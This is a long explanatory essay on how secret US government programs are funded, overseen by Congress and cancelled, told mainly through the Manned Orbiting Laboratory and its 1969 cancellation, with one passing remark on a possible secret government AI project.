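# How Secret Government Programs Are Cancelled: The Manned Orbiting Laboratory, Later Cases, and a Secret AI Project

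## How secret programs are approved, funded and ended

A classified government program is one whose existence, purpose, cost or technical content can legally be disclosed only to approved people. Governments use classified programs to develop weapons, build spy satellites and run intelligence operations. Some cost billions of dollars, and governments sometimes cancel them, as they do public programs. The best documented case is the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), a US Air Force space station with a hidden spy camera. President Richard Nixon cancelled it in June 1969, after the government had spent well over a billion dollars on it and before anyone had flown in it.

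Secrecy could make a program easier or harder to cancel, because few people know enough to either defend or attack it. This also matters for a possible secret government AI project, in which a state would own or direct the most advanced AI development and classify it. The public record shows no such project as of December 2026. Most of the detailed evidence on secret programs comes from the United States, which publishes its rules for them even when it hides the programs.

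### What a program can hide

A government can hide that a program exists, what it is for, or what it costs. With MOL, it hid the purpose. The Air Force presented the station as a way to find out what military use people in orbit might have, according to the NRO's *History of MOL*, while the real mission was to photograph the Soviet Union. (The NRO, or National Reconnaissance Office, runs US spy satellites.) A false or partial public explanation like this is called a cover story. The government at one time hid the existence of Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project of the late Cold War. For the CIA's programs, taken together, it hides mainly the cost. The public knows that the agency exists and roughly what it does, but the government publishes no budget for it.

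An outsider who knows that a program exists can ask about it, and one who also knows its cost can propose a cut. To judge whether the program is worth the money, an outsider also needs to know its purpose and usually some of its technical content. Clearance, which is official approval to know a secret, is granted program by program, so a senator or a general may know one program in detail and have never heard of another.

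### Special access programs

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret. Federal law (50 U.S.C. § 3348) defines a special access program as any program with "need-to-know" or access controls beyond those a department normally applies at these levels.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, has described how the Pentagon sorts these programs. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself classified, though the department still reports it to Congress. A waived program is exempt from the normal reports, and only eight senior members of the defense committees may learn of it. Any of these programs can contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, so someone cleared for a program may not know about a project inside it.

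That description is based on a 2013 instruction, which the Department of Defense (2024) has since reissued. A U.S. Air Force (2017) directive allows slightly more people to know about a waived program: the chair, the senior minority member and the staff director of each defense and intelligence committee with a role in overseeing it, and others if the Secretary of Defense or the deputy agrees. Under either document, most members of those committees don't know the program exists.

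Officials sometimes make programs secret for reasons other than protecting technology. Inside Defense reported that James Woolsey, a Navy under secretary in the late 1970s and later director of the CIA, often sought secret status for purchasing programs purely to get around oversight rules. That was before Congress wrote most of the reporting rules that now apply.

### What Congress must be told

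The main rules for the Defense Department are in section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress first passed in 1987. The department may not start a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, and the appropriations committees' defense subcommittees). The section does not give the committees a veto. If the department plans to change a program's classification or make secret information about it public, it must give them 14 days' notice and its reasons, or less notice in exceptional circumstances. The Secretary of Defense can withhold details from the committees case by case on national security grounds, but must still give them to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

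This section does not require the department to notify the committees separately when a program ends, though the department must tell them if it terminates the *policy* it uses to designate special access programs.

Congress could once infer that a special access program had ended when it dropped out of an annual report. Each March the Secretary had to send the committees a description of every such program in the budget, with its milestones, past costs and estimates for future years. According to a note in the Code, this requirement lapsed on 31 December 2021, as did the requirement for a yearly report on new programs. The department may well still send both reports, since the committees control its money and can ask for them, but the statute no longer seems to require it.

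The intelligence agencies' version is the controlled access program, which has better rules on endings. The rules are in section 3091a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*. An agency head must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the congressional leaders before setting up a program. If the program began after late December 2024, the agency may not spend money on it until it has notified them. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, briefs the same people at least twice a year. Each agency also sends them an annual list of the compartments it has ended, so Congress may not learn of an ending until months later.

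Besides these specific rules, the president has a general duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, section 3091, sets out this duty but allows an activity to begin without the committees' approval. Another section, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires agencies to report significant failures in writing. This requirement may matter more for cancellation than any rule about endings, because a failure is often the reason to cancel. But it is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and the agency reporting the failure is the first to apply that test.

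Section 3093 requires a written finding by the president for covert actions, which the president normally reports to the committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only a few congressional leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* examines this exception. Section 3348a of the U.S. Code covers secret programs in parts of the government that the other statutes do not cover. Congressional leaders must get 30 days' notice, and the office concerned may not spend anything until its head has briefed them.

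None of this existed in 1969. Even now, Congress sets much looser conditions for stopping a secret program than the firm ones it sets for starting one. This is understandable, since legislators worry mostly about programs they haven't been told about, but it means that less is documented when a program ends than when it begins.

### Where the money comes from

Like MOL, a program can draw on both white money, which appears in the public budget, and black money, which sits in classified parts of the budget.

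An agency drafts its budget request, and the White House adjusts it and sends it to Congress as part of the president's budget. The authorizing committees then approve programs and set limits, and the appropriations committees provide the money. For secret programs, both work through a classified annex, the secret part of a bill or of the report that goes with it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annex for intelligence contains a schedule of the amounts for each activity, which has "the legal status of public law" although the public cannot read it. The appropriations committees and the president receive copies, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules.

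According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, agencies could spend what the president had requested for fiscal year 2026 only as the schedule modified it. On paper, Congress can therefore end a secret program by changing one number in a document that outsiders never see. The appropriators disclose just as little publicly. The explanatory statement for the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* has a single sentence on classified programs, which refers the reader to the annex.

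After Congress approves the money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, releases it in portions. For example, OMB (2025) released Pentagon funds that included intelligence money in a letter of 13 November 2025. The receiving agency divides its share among its offices, and a contracting officer commits the money by signing a contract. Each step needs someone who is allowed to know at least that the budget line exists.

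The public sees only totals for US intelligence spending, which is divided into two programs. The National Intelligence Program is for the agencies that serve the whole government, and the Military Intelligence Program is for the armed forces' own needs. According to the office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a 2007 law requires the director to publish the first total. The Pentagon publishes the second voluntarily.

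Congress appropriated $73.3 billion to the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). (The Defense Department now also uses the name Department of War.) The requests for fiscal year 2027 are higher, at $81.9 billion for the national program (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and $50.0 billion for the military program (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*).

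The two requests total $131.9 billion. The request a year earlier was $115.5 billion, of which $33.6 billion was for the military program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The military program therefore accounts for the whole increase of $16.4 billion, but the published figures don't show what the money would buy. They also leave out secret programs that aren't intelligence programs, such as a stealth aircraft in development.

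### Who can end a program

Five kinds of actor can stop a secret program, and they need different amounts of knowledge to do it.

| Who | How they can end it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| President | Orders the work to stop, or leaves it out of the next budget request | That the program exists, and enough about its cost and value to overrule the officials who want it |
| Department head, such as the Secretary of Defense | Stops the work and ends the contracts | Cost, progress, and what rival programs can do, including those of other agencies |
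| Director of National Intelligence | Leaves the program out of the national intelligence request, or finds in the yearly review that it is no longer justified | The purpose of each controlled access program and what it has delivered |
| Authorizing committees | Set its amount to zero in the classified schedule and get both houses to agree | Which line of the schedule pays for it, and what the line buys; for a waived program few members know either |
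| Appropriations committees | Provide no money | The same, in enough detail to defend the cut against the department |

The requirement in the last column is hard to meet even for a program that is not secret. The government has disclosed the existence and purpose of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, and the $23 billion that one law gave it. But the Pentagon did not give Congress a full breakdown of that money or a final design. The Senate Appropriations Committee reported that the defense subcommittees were therefore "unable to effectively assess resources" for the program's parts and had asked for a spending plan within 60 days. If appropriators can know so little about a program that the president announces in public, formal access to a secret one may not help them much.

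The committees can also disagree with each other. In the early 2000s, appropriators kept funding a spy satellite program that the Senate had voted to end, according to a debate reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (2004).

A secretary who cancels a program can't freely spend the savings elsewhere. The defense committees must first approve moving more than $15 million or 20 percent of a research or procurement line, whichever is less, into or out of that line. This presumably holds for classified lines too, in which case the committees may learn that a program has ended from a request to move its money.

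### What counts as a cancellation

Cancellation here means a decision to end the work itself. After a cut or a delay, the work continues on a smaller budget or a longer schedule. MOL had several years of tight funding before 1969, and the NRO's history records that the cuts stretched its schedule and raised its cost, which strengthened its opponents' case. A transfer moves the work to another agency or program, while a renaming may change only the paperwork.

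Outsiders can usually tell these apart when a program is public, because they can see whether the same contractor is still hiring for the same factory. They often can't when the program is secret, and an official who announces that it is over may be describing any of them. Congress has some protection, because intelligence agencies must notify it before they move a capability out of a controlled access program, unless there is an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganization would otherwise interrupt access. The Pentagon's yearly report on new special access programs also had to identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which would expose an old program under a new name. That report is one of the two whose legal basis lapsed in 2021.

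### The cases nobody can study

Researchers can study a secret program's cancellation only if someone has declassified it, leaked it or announced it. Recent cases are scarce because, under the Pentagon guidance that Inside Defense described, special access papers stay classified until the end of the 40th year after their date, and officials can seek extensions. On that schedule, the newest papers automatically declassified so far date from 1985. Cases that ended in a public quarrel or a lawsuit are probably overrepresented compared with quiet endings. Programs that should have been stopped but are still running in secret don't appear at all.

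Intelligence agencies send Congress yearly lists of ended compartments, which would fill part of this gap, but those lists are secret too. The known cases can show how secrecy helped or hindered a particular decision, but not how often secret programs end or whether public ones end more often.

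## What was secret about the Manned Orbiting Laboratory

Researchers can study MOL closely because the NRO released about 20,000 pages on it in 2015. *History of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) Program* (Berger, 1970) gives the fullest account. Berger was a government historian who worked part-time on the program from 1966, and his account had only reached 1967 when Nixon cancelled MOL. *The DORIAN Files Revealed* (Outzen, 2015) contains this history with some passages still censored, chiefly the figures for the camera's expected resolution.

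The MOL station itself was never secret. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced it at a press conference on 10 December 1963, when he also cancelled Dyna-Soar, an Air Force spaceplane. He said a two-man laboratory would go up in late 1967 or early 1968 to find out what military use people could be in space, and that it had no specific military mission. President Lyndon Johnson announced on television on 25 August 1965 that development would go ahead. The public knew who the crew members were, which rocket would carry them and roughly what some of the experiments involved. The government hid the station's spy camera, code-named DORIAN.

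The cover story was fairly close to the truth at first. In December 1963 spying was only one candidate mission. Eight days before McNamara's announcement, the camera maker Eastman Kodak had begun a secret study of what a person could add to satellite photography, but the experiments the Air Force proposed the next spring also covered spacewalks, navigation and the effects of weightlessness. At a budget meeting in December 1964, McNamara and three other senior officials agreed to put military observation first. By May 1965 Brockway McMillan, the NRO's director, was calling better optics the program's primary objective.

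The public explanation barely changed. Johnson told viewers that MOL would bring "new knowledge about what man is able to do in space". The day before, McNamara had given him a memo that listed the program's first goal as photographing important targets, starting in late 1968.

### The station and its camera

The crew would ride into orbit in a modified NASA Gemini capsule, on top of a laboratory about the size of a small house trailer. They would open a hatch in the base of the capsule, move through a passage into the laboratory and work there for up to 30 days. They would then return to Earth in the capsule with the film.

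A camera in orbit moves so fast over the ground that its pictures smear unless it turns to follow the target. The crew would use a spotting telescope to check that a target was free of cloud, then point the main camera and adjust its motion until the image held still. In 1964 the NRO tested this pointing and tracking on a simulator built by Lockheed. Operators took about three to eight seconds to find and center a target, and they cut the remaining image motion to less than 0.1 percent of the ground's apparent speed. The Air Force also expected the crew to choose the best angle, make repairs and respond quickly in a crisis. It said cloud alone spoiled half the photographs on a typical unmanned flight.

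The Air Force's main argument to McNamara in 1965 was that it needed more detailed pictures from space. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American aircraft had flown very low to take pictures that could identify Soviet equipment and convince President Kennedy. The Air Force wanted pictures from space that showed objects smaller than a foot across. It planned to use a mirror about 60 inches wide, and by 1966 Kodak was preparing to test 72-inch mirrors.

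### Keeping the purpose secret

The United States did not admit to photographing other countries from space, partly to avoid provoking the Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. Officials were supposed to avoid even the word "reconnaissance". MOL made this secret hard to keep, because anyone who knew its orbit could guess its purpose. To cover the Soviet Union it had to pass near the poles, and the Air Force planned to launch the crews from Vandenberg, in California. General John Martin, who then ran the NRO's staff, had warned in January 1964 that there was "no other credible reason" for such a vehicle to fly a low polar orbit. He wanted to launch from Florida instead. But a rocket from Florida would have had to either fly over populated areas or avoid them by turning, which would have reduced its payload by 10 to 15 percent.

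After Johnson's announcement, the Soviet news agency Tass pointed out that the Americans launched their spy satellites from Vandenberg. The secrecy therefore did little to stop the Soviet Union from guessing MOL's purpose, though it may have protected the camera's details and spared both governments an open admission.

The launch site also caused trouble in Congress. Florida's politicians feared losing work to California, and at a Senate hearing in February 1966 Senator Spessard Holland repeatedly asked why MOL needed a polar orbit. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, could only answer that the program required it. The Air Force had an easier time in the House. George Miller, the chairman of the space committee, told officers that he did not want to know MOL's mission and steered committee members away from the subject. The committee then looked for duplication between MOL and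 NASA's programs without asking what MOL was for.

NASA had already attempted a comparison under similar limits, after the Pentagon asked it in January 1965 whether its Apollo spacecraft, the main alternative to MOL, could do MOL's job. NASA's two top officials were cleared for DORIAN, but the team doing the study was not, and the Air Force told the team that it had dropped the large telescope experiment. The team concluded that Apollo could handle everything. Michael Yarymovych, a NASA engineer who learned MOL's real purpose in March, said that his colleagues were "just wasting their time". The Air Force briefed several of them in April, but they still had to base their report on the uncleared information. Apollo would probably have lost anyway, since its rockets cost more and would not be available until mid-1969.

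Contractors were much worse at keeping the same secret. In the spring of 1965, all four companies competing to build the laboratory discussed the supposedly deleted telescope in their presentations, according to a NASA official who attended.

### Two chains of command and two kinds of money

The Air Force ran the station and the NRO ran the camera. General Bernard Schriever, a veteran of the Air Force's missile programs, became MOL's director. His deputy in California, General Russell Berg, oversaw the laboratory, the capsule and the system as a whole. General Martin, by then head of the NRO's office in California, managed the camera and all the secret contracts, and answered to the NRO's director rather than to Schriever.

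Schriever wanted a single chain of command. He argued to McMillan that MOL was "too big, and the image is too well established, to hide". McMillan sided with Martin, who thought he could not protect the NRO's secrets or do his job properly if someone else controlled the camera. When Schriever asked Martin to keep him informed, Martin said he would try but could not report every discussion with the NRO's director. In November 1965 Martin blocked another attempt to give Schriever authority over the secret work.

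Both sides had a reasonable case. Martin's office had experience with spy satellites, and the camera shaped most of the station's design. But the arrangement left MOL's director without full control of the part most likely to delay the program. The two chains of command met in Alexander Flax after September 1965, when he became director of the NRO while remaining the Air Force's assistant secretary for research.

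MOL's money was divided in a similar way. Most NRO programs had no public budget, but officials openly asked Congress for MOL's funds and restricted only the details of the camera. White money went through the ordinary Air Force system. The NRO's comptroller released the black money directly to Martin, under an agreement that Flax and Schriever signed in November 1965.

The public contracts could therefore give a misleading picture of the work. General Electric's initial contract was worth $4.9 million, but less than $1 million of that was white, or unclassified. In August 1966 Kodak received a $258 million contract to develop the camera, which was more than MOL's whole budget for fiscal year 1967. Members of Congress without clearance could see that MOL was expensive, but not how much of the money was for a camera.

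### Rising costs and later flights

The estimates below don't all cover the same number of flights, so part of the difference between them comes from changes to the plan.

| Date | Estimated cost | First flight with a crew |
|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | $593 million for the basic design that McNamara chose | Late 1967 or early 1968 |
| Approval, mid-1965 | About $1.5 billion to $1.65 billion | Late 1968 |
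| May 1966 | $1.75 billion for seven flights | December 1969 |
| Early 1969 | About $3 billion | 1972 |

The program ran short of money almost immediately. For fiscal year 1967 the Air Force planned to request $395 million, which Flax cut to about $374 million. McNamara allowed $150 million. Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, had warned him that a first flight in April 1969 would require about $294 million, and that the contractors needed at least $230 million to keep working properly. According to Berger, this was the first budget affected by the growing cost of the Vietnam War.

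Then in December 1965 Kodak reported that the camera would be late. It could not deliver the first set of optics until October 1969, which moved the first flight to January 1970. Berg saw one advantage in the delay, since the program would nearly fit a budget of $230 million. The late camera makes it hard to say how much of the slip came from underfunding. More money in 1967 would have kept other contractors on schedule, but it probably would not have produced a useful flight in 1968 or early 1969, because the camera would not have been ready.

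The Air Force pressed Kodak for an earlier date. In February 1966 Brown told a House subcommittee that the first crew would not fly before mid-1969. By April, MOL officials had worked out that the flight could slip to April 1970, and the committee overseeing the program decided to make no unclassified announcement about further delays. General Harry Evans, who ran the program's Pentagon office, feared that another delay might end MOL as a manned spy system.

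The contractors also expected higher costs than the Air Force did. In May 1966 they estimated that a nine-flight program would cost $2.8 billion, while Berg's office estimated $2.06 billion for the same plan. The committee then cut two flights, which lowered the official estimate to $1.75 billion. Schriever warned that the program might not stay within this figure, which included no reserve for surprises. The contractors' estimate was closer to the 1969 figure.

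MOL still had supporters in Congress. Evans and his staff briefed selected members and asked for another $80 million. Congress added $50 million in August 1966, and Foster found $28 million inside the Pentagon, which brought the program's funding for the year to $228.4 million. But another budget crisis soon followed, and officials made three major revisions to the schedule in 1967 alone.

Meanwhile, the crewless satellites that MOL had to outperform were improving.

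### Better cameras without a crew

According to the NRO, the early studies that favored MOL compared it with the first version of GAMBIT, an unmanned satellite for close-up photography. A 1967 study found that GAMBIT had never shown anything smaller than 15.5 inches across, and that on most flights the smallest objects it could show were 30 inches across or more.

The NRO had already begun a replacement, GAMBIT-3, in February 1964, and it first flew in July 1966. GAMBIT-3 would cost $200 million to $300 million to develop. Before Johnson approved MOL, Charles Schultze, the director of the Bureau of the Budget (now the OMB), questioned whether its sharper pictures were worth over a billion dollars more. He withdrew his objection when the Pentagon told him that manned and unmanned versions of the DORIAN camera differed in cost by only $300 million to $400 million, but he kept the right to reopen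 the question if that figure rose. Outzen replaced the exact resolution targets for both GAMBIT-3 and DORIAN with "better than one foot", so readers of the published history can't see how large MOL's advantage would have been.

The CIA was working on HEXAGON, which would search wide areas and stay in orbit for six months or more with an enormous load of film. It would not take close-up pictures like DORIAN's, but a government with both HEXAGON and GAMBIT-3 would need MOL less.

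Automation also weakened the case for the crew. Edwin Land, who invented the Polaroid camera and advised the White House on reconnaissance, argued in August 1965 that existing technology could be adapted to do the pointing and tracking that the Air Force wanted people for. The White House science advisers got the Pentagon to agree that MOL would also be able to fly without a crew. By February 1966 MOL's own officials were reporting that the automatic version could take pictures as sharp as the crewed version's if it flew lower.

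The Air Force then relied more on other arguments. A crew could get the camera working sooner and, by avoiding cloud, photograph perhaps 18 to 20 percent more targets. In simulations, crews took almost three times as many pictures of especially valuable targets, although the science advisers doubted the simulations were realistic. Brown estimated that including a crew added $318 million to the cost of development. One adviser, who accepted that people should fly on MOL, told the NRO's staff that the Pentagon was "killing itself in attempts to justify the man".

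Schultze asked for a new review in March 1966. That October, McNamara told him the crew would stay because he was more confident that a manned system would reach the required sharpness. This was a sensible engineering argument while the automatic equipment was untested, but it would weaken as that equipment improved. If the camera could work without a crew, the government could publicly cancel MOL and keep the camera, as some officials proposed.

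### Objections inside the government

In 1965 the State Department and the CIA both let MOL go ahead. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, had warned that other countries might treat a manned spy station like the U-2, or mistake it for a weapon. Secretary of State Dean Rusk expected some international trouble but did not think it serious enough to stop the program. Admiral William Raborn, the CIA director, supported getting the sharpest pictures feasible, provided someone weighed them against the cost, the time and the importance of the intelligence.

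By 1968 opposition had grown in both the State Department and the CIA. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow and by then one of the State Department's most senior officials, objected to the program. In May the CIA concluded after a review that MOL's photographs would be useful but were unlikely to change any important intelligence estimates, the government's formal judgments about matters such as Soviet military strength.

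In the earlier dispute over the crew, MOL's supporters had spent two years arguing that people would help the camera take better pictures. The review raised the question of whether better pictures would change the conclusions of the officials who used them. If they would not, the case for MOL was weak even if its supporters were right about the crew.

The CIA had a competing interest because it was developing HEXAGON, which it had hoped might also replace GAMBIT. But its analysts would be among the main users of MOL's pictures, so the Air Force could not easily dismiss its doubts.

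## How the laboratory was cancelled between January and June 1969

The CIA restated its doubts about MOL shortly before Nixon took office. In late November 1968 a Pentagon group under John Foster, the research director, finished a paper on whether to continue the program. Foster concluded that the pictures were worth the $1.8 billion still needed for development and another $100 to $200 million a year for operations. He asked for $575 million for fiscal year 1970, and the deputy secretary, the comptroller and Johnson's science adviser agreed. According to Berger's history for the NRO, Richard Helms, the CIA director, replied on 6 December that the paper was too optimistic. He thought the pictures would be useful but not worth the cost.

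Nixon kept both Foster and Helms, but most of the officials around them changed. Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, had criticized McNamara in Congress for spending too little on MOL. He now wanted to cut at least $3 billion from the $80.6 billion defense budget that Johnson had left him. Laird gave most decisions on spy satellites to his deputy, David Packard. Robert Mayo, the new director of the Bureau of the Budget, also had orders to find savings. His permanent staff already wanted to cut spy satellites, according to an internal history of HEXAGON by the NRO (1974).

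### Mayo's case against the camera

The Air Force at first had only 20 to 30 minutes to brief Packard on MOL. Ivan Selin, of the Pentagon's systems analysis office, had meanwhile told Packard that MOL's pictures didn't matter much to the department, or that it could get them far more cheaply if they did. Foster and Flax learned of this, asked for a longer meeting, and got one on Saturday, 8 February. General James Stewart, who ran MOL's Pentagon office, told Packard that only money now limited the program's pace, and that the program needed large sums over the next two years to avoid waste. MOL's officials later heard that Packard's reaction was "reasonably favorable".

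Five days later Packard received a much more detailed opposing argument. Mayo (1969) named three programs that offered large savings: MOL, HEXAGON and reconnaissance drones. He pointed out that MOL's estimated cost had grown from $1.5 billion to $3.2 billion, and he thought ending it would save about $2 billion.

Mayo accepted that MOL's pictures would be sharper than GAMBIT-3's, but he doubted that the extra detail would change any decision about American forces. From July 1969, GAMBIT-3 would be able to stay in orbit for 18 to 20 days, and it was due to get a better lens in 1971. Each of its pictures covered about 15 times as much ground as one of MOL's. In a later paper, Mayo put the cost of a GAMBIT-3 mission at $23 million and of a MOL mission at about $150 million.

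He also argued that photographs could not show many of the most important facts about Soviet weapons, such as a missile's accuracy, its reliability or the power of its warhead. Intercepted signals were often a better source. The United States had never clearly seen the Galosh, presumably an antimissile weapon, outside its canister.

American planners already assumed the worst. They wanted enough missiles and bombers to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population even after a Soviet surprise attack. New weapons took about five years to deploy, so even with better pictures of existing Soviet weapons, planners would still have had to allow for what Soviet engineers might build in the meantime.

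This was the most damaging part of Mayo's paper, because Foster's side had justified MOL mainly by its value for decisions about weapons costing billions of dollars. Pentagon officials replied that MOL would be far better than GAMBIT-3 at detecting aircraft, missiles and submarines, and that it would help police an arms control treaty. They also said it would inform decisions on future forces, but this did not answer the objection that planners would assume the worst anyway.

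Mayo could make this case only because he had access to secrets that newspapers and ordinary members of Congress did not. His paper relied on the planned improvements to GAMBIT-3, signals-intercept satellites, and a classified letter about MOL that Helms had written in May 1968.

Mayo did not win at first. Packard asked for cheaper versions of MOL, and Robert Seamans, the new Secretary of the Air Force, recommended four crewed flights and no uncrewed ones, for $556 million in fiscal 1970. Packard approved this plan on 6 March. The first crew was to fly in February 1972.

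### What the public critics could see

MOL also had critics in Congress and the press, so there was public debate before it was cancelled, but much of that debate was about the cover story.

Robert Benson, who had worked in the Pentagon comptroller's office, attacked the program in "How the Pentagon Can Save $9 Billion", an article in *The Washington Monthly*. He wrote that MOL "ought to rank dead last on any rational scale of national priorities". He called it a carbon copy of NASA's work and said it survived because the Air Force wanted a share of the glamour of space. Representative John Brademas put the article into the *Congressional Record* on 26 February.

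Benson's verdict was reasonable given the Air Force's public description of the program, because NASA was already finding out what people could do in orbit. NASA had nothing like DORIAN, but the Air Force could not say so. Benson may have known more than he could print, given his old job, but his readers could judge only the public version.

Representative Durward Hall, who did know about the camera, saw the problem. During a secret briefing he urged Stewart to release more information, because colleagues who did not know MOL's specific purpose might judge it unfavorably. (Berger's text dates this briefing to 5 March, but his endnote gives 5 February, which would put Hall's warning before Benson's article appeared in the *Record*.)

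People who knew MOL's purpose did not always support it. John Blandford, an influential staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, had seemed sympathetic to the program. When Stewart told him that its cost would reach $3 billion, Blandford said the United States "could buy the Kremlin" for that. He said he could not support MOL if it was only for reconnaissance.

Stewart did better with staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who asked why GAMBIT-3 was not good enough. He showed them a satellite picture of a Soviet submarine with its missiles exposed, sharp enough to show objects a foot across. They could see that judging the missiles would require still more detail. But Edward Braswell, a staff member who had missed the picture, told Stewart that he needed more striking examples. Braswell said Stewart also needed an unbiased, well-informed champion, but none of MOL's many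 supporters in the Pentagon was unbiased.

The cover story was also beginning to fail. On 5 May the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported on MOL's money troubles and openly called it a reconnaissance satellite. Readers could now tell what MOL was for, but they still could not compare it with GAMBIT-3 or HEXAGON, the comparison that decided its future. The government declassified those two programs only in September 2011, according to the NRO's *Declassified Records*.

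Most of the critics focused on a bigger program, Safeguard, which was Nixon's plan to defend American missile bases with antiballistic missiles. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, said the effort to cut military spending would go beyond Safeguard. He listed 15 programs for possible savings, including MOL.

### Nixon's first choice

The Bureau of the Budget did not accept Packard's decision of 6 March as final. Its officials told Stewart that the whole program should end, and Mayo prepared to take the question to Nixon.

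On 24 March, Seamans gave Packard six possible budgets for MOL, ranging from nothing to $556 million, and advised him to fund the program at or near the full amount or else terminate it. MOL's main contractors had about 15,000 people at work, and many of them would have to be paid for longer if the program slowed down. By April, Stewart's staff estimated that cutting the 1970 budget to $360 million would delay the first crewed flight by up to a year and add at least $360 million to the total cost. A partial cut was therefore the most wasteful choice. But making this argument was risky, because the government badly wanted savings in 1970 and the argument left cancellation as the only sensible way to get them from MOL.

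Laird made one more small cut anyway. On 2 April he told the House Armed Services Committee that he had reduced the request to $525 million, which would delay the first launch by two or three months.

A week later, on 9 April, Mayo and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, met the president. The records differ on what Nixon decided. Berger wrote that Nixon cut MOL to $360 million and ended HEXAGON. Two days after the meeting, Berg sent the NRO's director a memo to sign (*HEXAGON Budget Issue*, 1969). According to the memo, Mayo and Kissinger had recommended ending both programs, and Nixon had tentatively agreed to cancel HEXAGON but only to reduce MOL.

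Stewart wrote to another general on 28 April that Nixon had declined to end MOL and had left its budget at $525 million, but had said he would like to spend less if practicable (Department of the Air Force, 1969). According to Stewart, Mayo later remembered $360 million as the least that would keep the program going, and James Schlesinger, one of Mayo's officials, somehow passed this figure to the Pentagon as the president's decision. *MOL Program Funding* (1969), an NRO briefing paper for Laird, reports instead that Nixon asked officials to consider $360 million and was willing to hear an appeal.

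The figure was probably a suggestion that the Pentagon mistook for an order. The accounts agree that Nixon refused to end MOL. He first chose to cancel HEXAGON, the more secret program.

Secrecy seems to have been part of the reason HEXAGON was nearly cancelled, because it made cancellation politically painless. Both Nixon and Laird had publicly supported MOL and had attacked McNamara for cancelling Air Force programs. The NRO's HEXAGON history suggests that they also considered the likely reaction to each cancellation. Outside the small group of satellite specialists, a HEXAGON cancellation "would go unnoticed", while ending MOL seemed certain to bring protests from the Pentagon, Congress and the aerospace industry.

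### How HEXAGON survived

HEXAGON's supporters reacted at once. Helms persuaded Nixon to wait two weeks, and Helms and Packard used the time to object. Packard had already concluded that if the government had to cancel a large spy satellite, it should cancel MOL.

They had already prepared their case in March, when Helms and Mayo argued about HEXAGON by letter. On March 31, officials completed a 33-page reply to Mayo's claims. Mayo had proposed replacing HEXAGON with CORONA, an older satellite that searched wide areas, used together with GAMBIT-3. The budget office had earlier estimated that this combination, with an improved CORONA, might save $750 million. The CIA, the NRO and two other intelligence organizations replied that CORONA could never show objects much smaller than about 4.5 feet without a complete redesign, which would cost as much as finishing HEXAGON. They wanted a resolution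 of 3 feet or better to check compliance with an arms control treaty.

If Nixon cancelled HEXAGON, he would also have to order more CORONA satellites almost immediately to avoid a gap in coverage. According to the memo that Berg forwarded, the NRO had 13 CORONAs left and planned to launch one every two months, so they would last about 26 months. New ones would take 24 to 28 months to build. Cancelling MOL would leave no such gap, because GAMBIT-3 was already flying and improving.

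On 21 April Mayo changed his recommendation. He asked Nixon to consider keeping HEXAGON and cancelling MOL, which would save about the same amount. He argued that HEXAGON would give members of Congress more confidence that the United States could police a treaty with the Soviet Union. He also considered MOL's intelligence value more questionable than HEXAGON's.

MOL's supporters had also used arms control as an argument, because they expected its sharp pictures to reveal small but important changes to Soviet weapons. However, each picture covered a circle only about a mile and a half across, so MOL could inspect a suspicious site but not search a country for hidden ones. HEXAGON could search, although its best pictures showed nothing smaller than 2 or 3 feet.

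The NRO's account of HEXAGON adds that evidence of large cost overruns in MOL was growing, and that MOL had surprisingly little support from influential members of Congress. Officials could imagine that Congress would cut MOL once it learned of the overruns, and that HEXAGON would suffer too. By late April Laird had come to support HEXAGON.

### The Pentagon divides

By mid-April some Pentagon officials were preparing to give up the crewed laboratory. *MOL* (Department of Defense, 1969), a draft memo from Laird to Nixon dated 17 April, recommended ending the manned program and developing its camera for an automatic satellite. The program cost $45 million a month, and officials calculated that each day of delay would reduce the possible savings by about $1.25 million.

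Stewart sent Seamans a draft written to support either continuing MOL or keeping only the camera (Department of the Air Force, *MOL FY 70 Program Options*, 1969). A later version, the NRO's *Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL)* (1969), ran to 24 pages and ended with the words "I recommend" followed by a blank space.

In that draft, Laird was to tell Nixon that he agreed with Helms that the extra information from the pictures was probably not worth the cost for broad intelligence estimates alone. He would instead defend its value for designing weapons and checking treaties. The draft still made a fairly strong case for the crew. With the same camera, a crewed MOL would probably bring back useful pictures at least a year earlier than an automatic satellite. Two crewed missions a year would photograph about 7,300 targets in the Soviet bloc and China and cost $270 million, while two automatic missions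 would photograph 5,650 and cost $140 million.

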